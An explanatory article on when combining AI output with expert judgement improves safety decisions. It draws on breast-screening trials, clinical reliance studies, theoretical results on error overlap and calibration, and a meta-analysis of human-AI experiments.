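# Combining AI output with expert judgement in safety decisions: when it improves outcomes

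## What counts as combining an AI's output with an expert's judgement?

A hybrid decision uses both the output of an AI system and the judgement of a trained expert, whichever makes the final decision. Doctors, pilots and plant operators make such decisions where a mistake can injure people, such as when they decide whether to call a patient back for more tests, divert an aircraft, or shut a valve when an alarm sounds. The AI may be a neural network that scores X-ray images, a language model that proposes a diagnosis, or a far simpler program that compares a pressure reading with a limit. Using both sometimes leads to better decisions than using either alone. How often it does depends a good deal on how people combine the two and how they count mistakes.

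To read a screening mammogram, a radiologist looks at X-ray images of both breasts and marks the examination as normal or abnormal. In Sweden, two radiologists do this independently. If either marks it abnormal, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further investigation. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, added a commercial AI system as a third reader at a Stockholm hospital. The system had performed best of the three in their 2020 comparison. Radiologists did not see the AI's score or each other's verdicts during the first reading, but they could see all of the AI's scores and markings during the discussion.

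Because all three readers saw images of the same 55,581 women, the researchers could work out what each set of first readers would have found. Two radiologists led to 250 diagnosed cancers, one radiologist plus the AI to 261, the AI alone to 246, and all three together to 269. Both combinations with the AI found more cancers than the two radiologists or the AI alone, but the recall rates complicate the comparison. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 screening studies, lists recall rates of 2.93% of women for two radiologists, 2.80% for one radiologist plus the AI, and 1.55% for the AI alone. The AI alone therefore found 15 fewer cancers than the radiologist-AI pair, and it sent roughly 700 fewer women for further investigation, nearly all of them healthy.

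"AI alone" describes only the first reading, since radiologists still held the discussion and decided on the recall. The team had also set the AI's threshold in advance, using older images, at the level where the AI plus one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. Because they chose that threshold for an AI working with a radiologist, we can learn little from these numbers about how well the AI would do with a threshold chosen for working alone.

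### The forms of combination

In most research, the AI's output serves as advice and the expert decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, and in over 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The advice can come at different points. In mammography, a "concurrent overlay" puts the AI's marks on the images while the radiologist reads them. Alternatively, the expert commits to a judgement before seeing the output, which leaves a record of what she would have decided unaided and prevents the output from influencing her initial reading. The Stockholm discussions worked roughly this way, although the radiologists involved were not always the ones who had done the first reading.

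An AI can also act as a second reader, with a vote of its own. The result then depends largely on the rule for disagreements. In breast screening, under an either-positive rule, the clinic recalls any woman the radiologist or the AI flags. Under arbitration, another radiologist settles the cases on which they differ. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) compares two workflows. In one, the AI's vote counts whenever it matches the first radiologist's. In the other, which is more cautious, it counts only when both say "no recall". In both workflows, a second human reads all other cases.

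Triage means using an AI score to decide how much expert attention a case gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10 and one radiologist read those with lower scores, so a human looked at every image. Other programmes have tested "gate-keeper" triage, in which the software clears the lowest-risk examinations and no radiologist sees them. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software cleared between 20% and 70% of examinations this way, depending on the study.

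At that point triage shades into delegation, which sends each case to the AI alone or to the expert alone by a rule fixed beforehand. Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, studied a version that they call decision referral. The software gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and there are two thresholds. Below the lower one the AI's "normal" stands; above the upper one its "suspicious" does; the radiologist gets the cases in between, where the AI is unsure. (Sossavi and colleagues file this under triage, so the labels in the literature need some care.)

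Arrangements also differ in whether the expert can override the AI, meaning make a decision that goes against its output. Experts can always override an AI that only advises them, but not one to which the decision has been fully delegated. In MASAI, which fell between the two, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of AI risk unless they saw an obvious false positive. Formal authority can also obscure how much the AI influences decisions. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) describes an "AI-companion" strategy in which the AI replaces one of two radiologists, a radiologist arbitrates disagreements, and decision authority "remains with the radiologist". The radiologist does keep that authority, but when the AI agrees with the remaining radiologist that an image is normal, no second radiologist sees the image and has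 the chance to object.

The last form is pooling by formula. If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20% and the AI puts it at 60%, a simple average gives 40%, and the clinic acts on that figure instead of choosing between the two estimates. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) distinguish this from what they call reliance, where the final answer is always either the human's or the AI's. Averaging, or a real exchange of information, can produce an answer that neither gave at the start.

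### Keeping score: misses and false alarms

Scoring starts from a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth about each case. For breast cancer this is usually a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased or dangerous cases that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reader leaves unflagged.

Researchers cannot always calculate sensitivity or specificity. In the Stockholm trial, only women with a positive reading had further investigation, so cancers that all three readers missed were not counted. Dembrower and colleagues could therefore compare how many cancers each set of readers found, but could not calculate either measure for any set.

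Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 10 of them are ill. The expert finds 7 of the ill people and raises 30 false alarms, while the AI finds 8 and raises 40. They flag 6 of the same ill people and 10 of the same healthy people. If the clinic refers everyone flagged by either, it finds 7 + 8 − 6 = 9 ill people, with 30 + 40 − 10 = 60 false alarms. If it refers only people flagged by both, it finds fewer ill people (6) but has fewer false alarms (10).

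To compare these results, we have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The last three columns of the table show the total harm, measured in false alarms, if one miss is as bad as 10, 18 or 50 false alarms.

| Rule for referral | Ill people found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost, miss = 10 | Cost, miss = 18 | Cost, miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 7 | 30 | 70% | 97.0% | 60 | 84 | 180 |
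| AI alone | 8 | 40 | 80% | 96.0% | 60 | **76** | 140 |
| Either flags | 9 | 60 | 90% | 93.9% | 70 | 78 | **110** |
| Both flag | 6 | 10 | 60% | 99.0% | **50** | 82 | 210 |

If a miss is less than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to require flags from both the AI and the expert. If it is more than 20 times as bad, either flag should be enough. Between 15 and 20, the AI alone beats both ways of combining it with the expert. So whether combining them is worthwhile depends on a value judgement about harm, even if the errors each makes stay the same. A ratio well above 20 seems plausible to many people for an untreated cancer. It is less obvious for an alarm that stops a chemical plant, because a needless shutdown has its own dangers.

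Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare these rules, because a clinic that referred nobody would make only 10 errors in 1,000 while missing every ill person. The both-flag rule, the most accurate of them, makes 14.

An either-positive rule can never lower sensitivity or raise specificity, however good or bad the AI is. Even software that flagged people at random would find some extra cancers. A report that a hybrid caught more disease therefore means little unless it also gives the number of false alarms. Ideally, it would also show whether the AI alone could have caught as much at a lower threshold.

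### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro and colleagues separate two meanings of "better". Augmentation means that the hybrid does better than the expert alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the expert alone and the AI alone; many papers call this complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues write the condition for synergy as

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) },

where L is the loss, a measure of error against the reference standard over the same set of cases.

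Studies often leave out the second term in the brackets, the AI's performance alone. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of practice recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. This is augmentation, but whether it is also synergy depends on how the AI would have scored alone on the same mammograms. Given these figures, the AI alone could have been worse than the radiologists, or better than them even when they had its help.

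Leaving out the AI-only arm can change a study's conclusion. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people sorting real from fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In a bird-identification task with the same interface, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. Without the AI-only arm, both tasks would have looked like successes, and the hotel-review task would have looked like the greater one because its gain over people alone was 14 points, compared with 9 for bird identification.

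The expert-only arm of a study may also differ from normal practice. ICT Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* reports 9.33 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI as a second reader, against 7.54 for the first human reader alone. But British screening normally uses two human readers, and a third when they disagree, so a radiologist working alone is not the arrangement that the AI would replace.

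Augmentation is still a worthwhile goal. Where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine, the practical choice is between the expert with the AI and the expert without it, and augmentation is the comparison a hospital or airline needs. Synergy also has limits as a yardstick. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a poor expert and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, that an average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients, and that synergy can be established only once the truth is known. It therefore can't help a doctor decide whether to believe the AI about the patient in front of her.

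Many hybrids lose their advantage because of that last problem. If the expert has the final say on the 1,000 people and accepts every AI output, the hybrid finds 8 ill people with 40 false alarms, just like the AI. If she ignores every output, it finds 7 with 30 false alarms, just like her. To do better than both, she has to choose well when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. Automation bias means giving the AI's output too much weight, for instance by accepting a wrong suggestion, and automation neglect means giving it too little. One person can make both mistakes in a single shift. Vaccaro and colleagues call much the same faults overreliance and underreliance.

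### The older debate: clinicians against formulas

Psychologists were debating the merits of experts and formulas long before clinics could use neural networks. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician's judgement or a statistical rule gives the more accurate forecast when both have the same data. One of his early cases was parole in Illinois. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and added up the points. Among men predicted to keep their parole, the rule was right 86% of the time, and two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time. Among those predicted to violate it, the rule was right 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists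 could also answer "uncertain", which the rule could not.

Later reviews found similar results. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and concluded that mechanical prediction was almost always at least as good as clinical prediction. A meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them it had no substantial advantage.

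Recht argues that the scoring method almost entirely determines whether the rule or the expert does better. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 80 of them will keep their parole. A rule that predicts all 100 will keep it is right 80 times. An expert who has only the same records and predicts that 10 of the men will break parole can expect to be right about 72 of the other 90 and 2 of the 10, or 74 in all. When there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the score is an average, an expert who departs from the best rule will score worse.

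An expert can improve on a formula when she knows something it leaves out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. If he has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows about it will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the formula still gives 90%. The example is still a strong argument for keeping an expert in the decision. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he insisted on counting how often their exceptions prove right, because people also make exceptions without good reason. His debate mostly treated the clinician and the formula as rivals. Combining them is harder, because the expert has to accept the formula's forecast in ordinary cases and override it only in the rare case where she knows something that changes the answer.

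### What "AI" covers, and what older research is worth

Recht treats Burgess's sum of 21 points as an early example of the same kind of method as AI, though few people would call it AI today. He calls any step-by-step procedure that turns data into a decision a mechanical rule. Some of these rules use fixed limits, such as an income threshold for a tax credit or a pressure alarm in a refinery. Others predict from rates in past cases, and Recht remarks that the fashionable name for these was machine learning a decade ago and is AI now. Language models belong in the second group, though they take in free text and answer in it.

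With all of these, the expert receives a flag, a score or a recommendation and has to decide how far to trust it. Studies of alarms and autopilots from decades ago therefore remain good evidence of how people come to rely on a machine that is usually right, or to ignore one that often gives false alarms. They are much weaker evidence about whether an expert and a machine together will do better than either alone today, because that depends on how accurate the machine is and which cases it gets wrong, and both have changed.

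The kinds of errors have also changed. An operator can learn that a certain alarm goes off whenever a pump starts, but it is harder to learn where a neural network will fail. Unlike an alarm, a language model can give a fluent justification for a wrong answer. However, Recht notes that software can now process far more of a patient's record than Meehl's tables could. If the broken leg is in the notes, a language model may find it. The expert's advantage then comes only from information missing from the notes, such as how the patient looked on walking in.

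## How can an expert and an AI together beat the better of the two?

An expert can improve on an AI only in cases that the AI gets wrong and the expert gets right. Suppose an expert and an AI each judge whether the same 100 patients are ill, without seeing each other's answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Expert wrong** | 16 | 4 |

Working alone, the AI is right about 74 + 16 = 90 patients and the expert about 74 + 6 = 80. They disagree about 22 patients, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. Someone who always knew which one to believe would get 74 + 6 + 16 = 96 right. Both are wrong about the last 4, so choosing between their answers can't get those right.

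Now the expert sees the AI's answers and has the final say. She overrides the AI in 3 of the 6 cases where it is wrong and she was right, but also in 4 of the 16 where it is right and she was wrong. With the 74 cases both got right, the total correct is 74 + 3 + 12 = 89. That is augmentation, since she scored 80 alone, but the clinic would have done slightly better by accepting every AI output.

As long as the final decision follows the two whenever they agree, the comparison with the AI comes down to a subtraction:

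correct hybrid decisions − correct AI decisions = rescued errors − wrong reversals

It doesn't matter how the AI works or why the expert overrode it. (If a miss is worse than a false alarm, we can add up the harm on each side instead of the number of cases.)

The expert in this example has some sense of when the AI is wrong. She overrides it in half of the 6 cases where it is wrong and in only a quarter of the 16 where it is right. But she still does worse than the AI alone, because she corrects 3 errors and introduces 4. To beat the AI, she would have to be more than 16/6, or about 2.7, times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. With a better AI that was right in 18 of the disagreements and wrong in 2, she would have to be more than nine times as likely.

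Even perfect choices can improve on the better source only in the smaller of the two disagreement groups, which here is 6 cases, because that source already gets the larger group right. The size of the smaller group depends on error overlap, the degree to which the expert and the AI are wrong on the same cases. The next table keeps their accuracies at 80% and 90% and changes only the overlap.

| Both wrong | Only expert right | Only AI right | Perfect chooser | Largest gain over the AI |
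|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 (errors independent) | 8 | 18 | 98 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 96 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the expert is never right when the AI is wrong. Including her in the decision therefore cannot improve on the AI's accuracy and may reduce it, even though she is right about 80% of patients.

### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

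Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, develop this kind of counting into a general theory and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The researchers score each of these three answers 1 if right and 0 if wrong, in the order clinician, AI, final decision, which gives eight possible "reliance patterns". In pattern 101, for instance, the clinician was right, the AI was wrong, and the clinician kept her answer.

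Whether a clinician and an AI together beat the better of the two depends on two conditions. Human Correction holds when clinicians keep a right answer despite a wrong AI more often than they keep a wrong answer despite a right AI. Algorithmic Correction holds when clinicians accept a needed correction from the AI more often than they give up a right answer for a wrong one. If the final decision always follows the clinician and the AI when they agree, there is synergy, meaning the pair is more accurate than either alone, exactly when both conditions hold. If we know which of the two is more accurate, we only need to check one condition. When the AI is more accurate, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the clinician. When the clinician is more accurate, Algorithmic Correction is enough for the same reason.

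Real clinicians sometimes depart from an answer that they and the AI shared. The general conditions for synergy allow for this, with P as the share of all decisions that show a pattern:

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

In both inequalities, the left-hand side is the net benefit of corrections and the right-hand side is the net damage from abandoning answers that the expert and the AI shared. Both must be correct because they only rearrange the definition of synergy. For the same reason, they can be used to find where a hybrid went wrong, but not to predict whether a new one will work.

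| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Rescues (101) | Wrong reversals (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 494 | 345 |
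| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 954 | 251 |

Synergy occurred in the last three studies, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was 3 to 11 points more accurate, and Human Correction failed. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven. Campagner and colleagues use the term "dominance trap" for cases where a strong AI prevents synergy, which they suggest can happen partly because people come to rely on the AI too much and stop correcting it.

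Their own counts fit that explanation badly. When clinicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time in the four failed studies and 64% to 90% of the time in the three successful ones, so there is little sign that the stronger AIs had made clinicians less willing to correct mistakes. The problem in the failed studies was automation neglect, with clinicians keeping their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time when the AI was right.

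Whether a clinician and an AI together do better than either alone may depend in good part on which of them is right more often when they disagree. In both the small-bowel and the colitis studies, clinicians rejected about 66% of the AI corrections they needed. But in the colitis study, clinicians had been right in 635 disagreements and the AI in 519, while in the small-bowel study the figures were 397 and 534. A stronger AI makes fewer errors for clinicians to correct and gives more right answers that they might overrule, so the same habits let the pair beat the better of the two in the colitis study but not in the small-bowel study.

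More than half of the gain in the colitis study can't have come from choosing between the clinician's answer and the AI's. Out of 4,336 final decisions, 70 more were correct than among the clinicians' first answers. A net 37 of those 70 came from cases where the clinician and the AI had both been wrong, or both right, and the final decision differed from both. Perhaps the clinicians benefited from a second look at the case, which might have helped them even without the AI.

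In the spinal X-ray study, orthopaedists' final answers were 9 percentage points more accurate than their first ones. The gain came from cases where the AI disagreed with them, in which they accepted 38 needed corrections and gave up only 5 right answers. They lost a little ground where the AI agreed with them, abandoning 16 right answers and only 10 wrong ones. This was the largest gain of the seven studies, but it comes from just 288 decisions by 7 orthopaedists.

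Campagner and colleagues also distinguish synergy from "appropriate reliance", which means accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. The colitis clinicians failed the first condition but still achieved synergy. An expert can also meet both conditions without achieving synergy. If our expert corrected 4 of the AI's 6 correctable errors but reversed 5 of its 16 right answers, she would meet both and still finish with 89, one fewer than the AI alone.

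Seven studies are too few to show that synergy is generally prevented when the AI is more accurate than the experts. Five used simulated AI systems, three came from a single project with 274 participants, and none varied the AI's accuracy while holding everything else constant. They do show that when the AI is more accurate, the condition to check is whether experts' overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

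### How can the decision-maker know whom to follow?

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask what pattern of trust could produce synergy. They divide cases into groups, such as clear and blurred images, within which the expert has one average error, h, and the AI another, a. They assume that the combined error in each group lies between the two:

c = (1 − w)a + wh

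Here w is the weight on the expert. If w is the same in every group, the overall combined error is a weighted average of the expert's and the AI's overall errors, so it can't be lower than the lower of the two. Fixed trust therefore never gives synergy in this model. Synergy is also impossible if one of the two is at least as good as the other in every group.

In one example, a doctor and an AI grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and half the patients are in each of two groups.

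| | Doctor's error | AI's error | Weight on doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.45** |

The doctor gives more weight to the AI in the group where it is better and to herself in the group where she is better, and the combined error of 0.45 is lower than the AI's 0.50. With equal weights in both groups, it would be 0.625. But giving more weight to whoever is better in each group does not guarantee an improvement over the AI alone. If the doctor's errors in the two groups were 1.00 and 0.50 and the AI's were 0.35 and 0.65, each one's average error would be unchanged, but the same weights would give a combined error of 0.53, which is worse than the AI alone.

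For an AI that is better on average, the exact condition is

(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, δₐ − δₕ)

H and A are the overall errors of the expert and the AI, E[w] is the average weight on the expert, and δₕ and δₐ are how far each one's error in a group is above its own average. The covariance on the right is large when the expert gets more weight in groups where the AI does unusually badly compared with her. In the table, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the combination's error is 0.05 lower than the AI's.

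The combination can still beat the better of the two when the expert and the AI both do worse on the same group, as they would with blurred images, provided their performance drops by different enough amounts. But not every group can do better than with the expert alone, because the AI would then have to be better than the expert in every group, and nothing could beat the AI alone. In the table, the error for patients in group 2 rises from 0.35 with the doctor to 0.46 with the combination. A hospital that reported only the average improvement would miss this increase.

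The model does not include a way to tell which group a patient belongs to. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever source is more confident can fail, even when both are perfectly calibrated. A source is perfectly calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of illness are ill. In a constructed example, two clinics have 100 patients each. The expert's estimates are the same in both clinics, and so are the AI's.

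| Expert's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Ill in clinic A | Ill in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In both clinics, 60 of the 75 patients whom the expert puts at 80% are ill, and so are 10 of the 25 whom she puts at 40%. The same holds for the AI, so both are calibrated. If an estimate over 50% counts as a diagnosis of illness, each is right about 75 of the 100 patients. If the clinics average the two estimates, or follow the more confident one, which gives the same diagnoses here, clinic B gets 80 right and clinic A only 60, worse than either source alone. If they instead diagnose illness only when both estimates exceed 50%, clinic A gets 90 right and clinic B only 70, but the estimates alone don't show which clinic is which.

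The theorem generalises this to any fixed rule that turns calibrated estimates into yes-or-no decisions. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same source, it does worse than the *least* accurate source on some set of cases. It can avoid this while following another source only when that source is completely certain, with an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, because the source giving it may be right far less than 95% of the time when the sources disagree. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a safe arrangement in which one source makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious errors.

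This is a worst-case result and clinic A is unusual, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It does show that calibration and good individual accuracy can't guarantee success. A guarantee needs something more, such as knowing that errors are independent, as Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem assumes for majority votes. That independence can't simply be assumed for an expert and an AI. The alternative is data on how the two behave together, with both answers and the true outcome recorded for the same cases. From such data, clinic A would quickly learn that its patients are healthy when the sources disagree.

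The theorem is consistent with the synergy that Campagner and colleagues found, because it applies to rules that use only the two estimates. A doctor with the final say can also use anything else she knows about the patient. The broken leg in Meehl's example is this kind of information.

### How much error overlap is too much?

A formula for combining a person's and an AI's judgements can account for the overlap between them if there is data on how both judge the same cases. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort 4,800 distorted images into 16 categories, such as cat, oven and truck, and ran five neural networks on the same images. They used labelled images to estimate, with a statistical model, how accurate the people and networks were and how closely their underlying scores were correlated. The correlation was about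 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

A person paired with a network was often more accurate than two people or two networks, because the judgements of a person and a network overlapped less. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity. It differs from synergy, in which a pair is more accurate than its better member alone. Complementarity occurred only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracies. For example, adding the weakest network to a person sometimes improved accuracy less than adding a second person did.

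Their formula also tells us about synergy, although they don't use it for that. Let h and m be the strength of the person's and the machine's evidence, both measured against the same amount of noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. The strength r of the best possible combination is given by

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

Subtracting m², the square of the machine's strength, leaves (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²), which is never negative. So if we know all the quantities and weight the two scores correctly, adding the person never hurts, and it helps except when h is exactly ρm. With m = 1 and h = 0.5, the combination has a strength of 1.12 if ρ is 0, 1.00 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.12 again if ρ is 0.8. The strength is higher again at 0.8 because the best formula then gives the person's score a negative weight, using it to cancel noise that both scores share. A doctor would probably not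 use a colleague's opinion this way.

Including confidence made the combination more accurate once the model had learned how to use it. On the most distorted images, the combination was right 63.6% of the time using only the chosen categories, and 68.6% when people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Accuracy reached 74.8% with the networks' full probabilities and a correction for typical errors in each category. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model to people working with language models and again learns the correlation from data.

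Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if the correlation between two sources' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better source. When both sources have the same accuracy, close to 50%, the threshold is roughly equal to that accuracy.

This claim is doubtful because its proofs are only sketches and the researchers apply the near-50% approximation well outside its range. For two sources with 80% accuracy, they give a correlation threshold of 0.8, but their formula gives 3.2, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. The claim also conflicts with the formula of Steyvers and colleagues, which implies that combining two equally good sources helps at any correlation below 1. Different assumptions don't seem to explain the conflict here. When two equally accurate sources disagree,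 picking one at random is right half the time, so picking the more confident one should do better if confidence is even slightly informative.

The data in the same paper support the weaker claim that high overlap can make synergy too small to matter but may not rule it out. Guo and colleagues formed 4,000 human-AI pairs from the distorted-image experiment. Pairs with overlap below their threshold gained 4.2% on average over the better source, and pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

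Experts often don't know how good a language model is, because models change often and people use them for tasks that nobody has tested them on. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a perfectly rational expert in this position. She can see how the AI's estimates relate to her own, but has only a rough idea of how they relate to the truth. She wants a rule for using the AI's estimates that is guaranteed to do no worse than ignoring them, so the standard is augmentation, not synergy.

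If she knew the AI's quality, any new information in its estimates would help her. Without that knowledge, she has a guarantee if the AI's estimates have at least some minimum relationship with the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If they do, a guaranteed improvement in numerical estimates exists only when

γ < δ × V

where γ is the highest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the lowest she thinks possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and V is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is error. If V is 0.5, the shared error can be up to half of δ. For a very precise expert with a V of 0.05, it can be only a twentieth. So the better the expert, the less overlap she can afford with an AI she hasn't tested. This explains why Donahue and colleagues can allow both sources to struggle with the same cases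 while Byun and Wilder are so strict about shared errors: the first result describes when a combination does succeed, and the second when someone can be sure of it in advance.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on general forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried to reduce the correlation with prompts, such as asking the model to reason against the obvious view. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative, and in that case the robust rule cut the squared error by about 6%. These forecasts are quite different from safety decisions, and newer models may err differently, but the results cast doubt on the assumption that an expert and a language model will make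 different mistakes. In practice, experts also have to judge how much of the AI's evidence they had already taken into account, which is difficult.

### Can the combination beat both on the same case?

When an expert and an AI each estimate a number, combining their estimates can give a result closer to the truth than either one. Suppose a plant operator expects a tank to reach its pressure limit in 20 minutes, an AI predicts 40, and the tank takes 30. Each estimate is off by 10 minutes, but their average is correct.

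This is compatible with the result that fixed weights never give synergy, because Donahue and colleagues average the *errors*, not the predictions, and assume that the combined error in each group lies between the operator's and the AI's. If one prediction is 10 minutes too high and the other 10 minutes too low, the average size of the errors is 10 minutes, but the average of the predictions is exactly right. If the operator and the AI are equally accurate, with no systematic error, a simple average of their predictions multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, averaging halves the mean squared error, and nobody has to know which prediction is closer in a given case.

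Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, concludes that a decision-maker who always picks one of the two answers can never achieve complementarity. This seems to contradict Campagner and colleagues, but Ferrario uses a stricter standard, comparing the hybrid on each case with whichever source did better on that case. For the 100 patients at the start, this raises the standard from 90 to 96, and nobody can exceed 96 by choosing between two answers. Averaging can beat even this standard when the answer is a number, as with the tank. It can't when the sources give probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome, because one of the two probabilities is always at least as close to the truth as any average of them.

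The stricter standard is useful for measuring how much a hybrid leaves unused, such as the 7 cases between the expert's 89 and the possible 96. But a clinic can't hire someone who always knows which source is right, so when it is deciding whether to use the AI alone, the hybrid has to beat 90.

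## What do pooled studies of human-AI decisions show?

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (augmentation), but slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (no synergy). Results varied widely between experiments, and none took place during real work.

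### Which experiments are in the pool?

In July 2023, the team searched the Web of Science, a general index of research, and two computing and information-systems libraries for studies published since January 2020. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. Each had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Many papers tested several conditions or used several measures, so the 74 papers gave 370 comparisons.

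Every study in the pool had to report an AI-only result, so augmentation cannot be mistaken for synergy. But the search may have missed relevant medical work. An abstract had to contain a term such as "experiment", "user study" or "laboratory study", and the team did not search a specialist medical database. A radiology paper whose abstract said "reader study" or "randomised trial" but used none of the required terms could enter the pool only through the citations of a paper already in it.

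To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the team converted every result to Hedges' g:

g ≈ (hybrid's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The effect size g is a difference divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much scores vary between participants, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. This unit has a drawback for safety decisions. A 5-point loss in accuracy gives a g of −1 when the standard deviation is 5 points and −0.33 when it is 15, although it leads to the same number of extra wrong diagnoses.

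### The average result

| Hybrid compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | **−0.23** | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone | **0.64** | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

If the standard deviation is 10 points, the average hybrid would be 6.4 points more accurate than people alone and 2.3 points less accurate than whichever of people or AI was better. It did no worse than the AI alone and may have done better, though the interval for that difference includes zero. The first and third rows are compatible because the baseline in the first row is the AI in 249 comparisons and people in the other 121. Always using the AI alone would therefore not have beaten the hybrids on average, but someone who knew which of the two was better in each experiment would have beaten them slightly.

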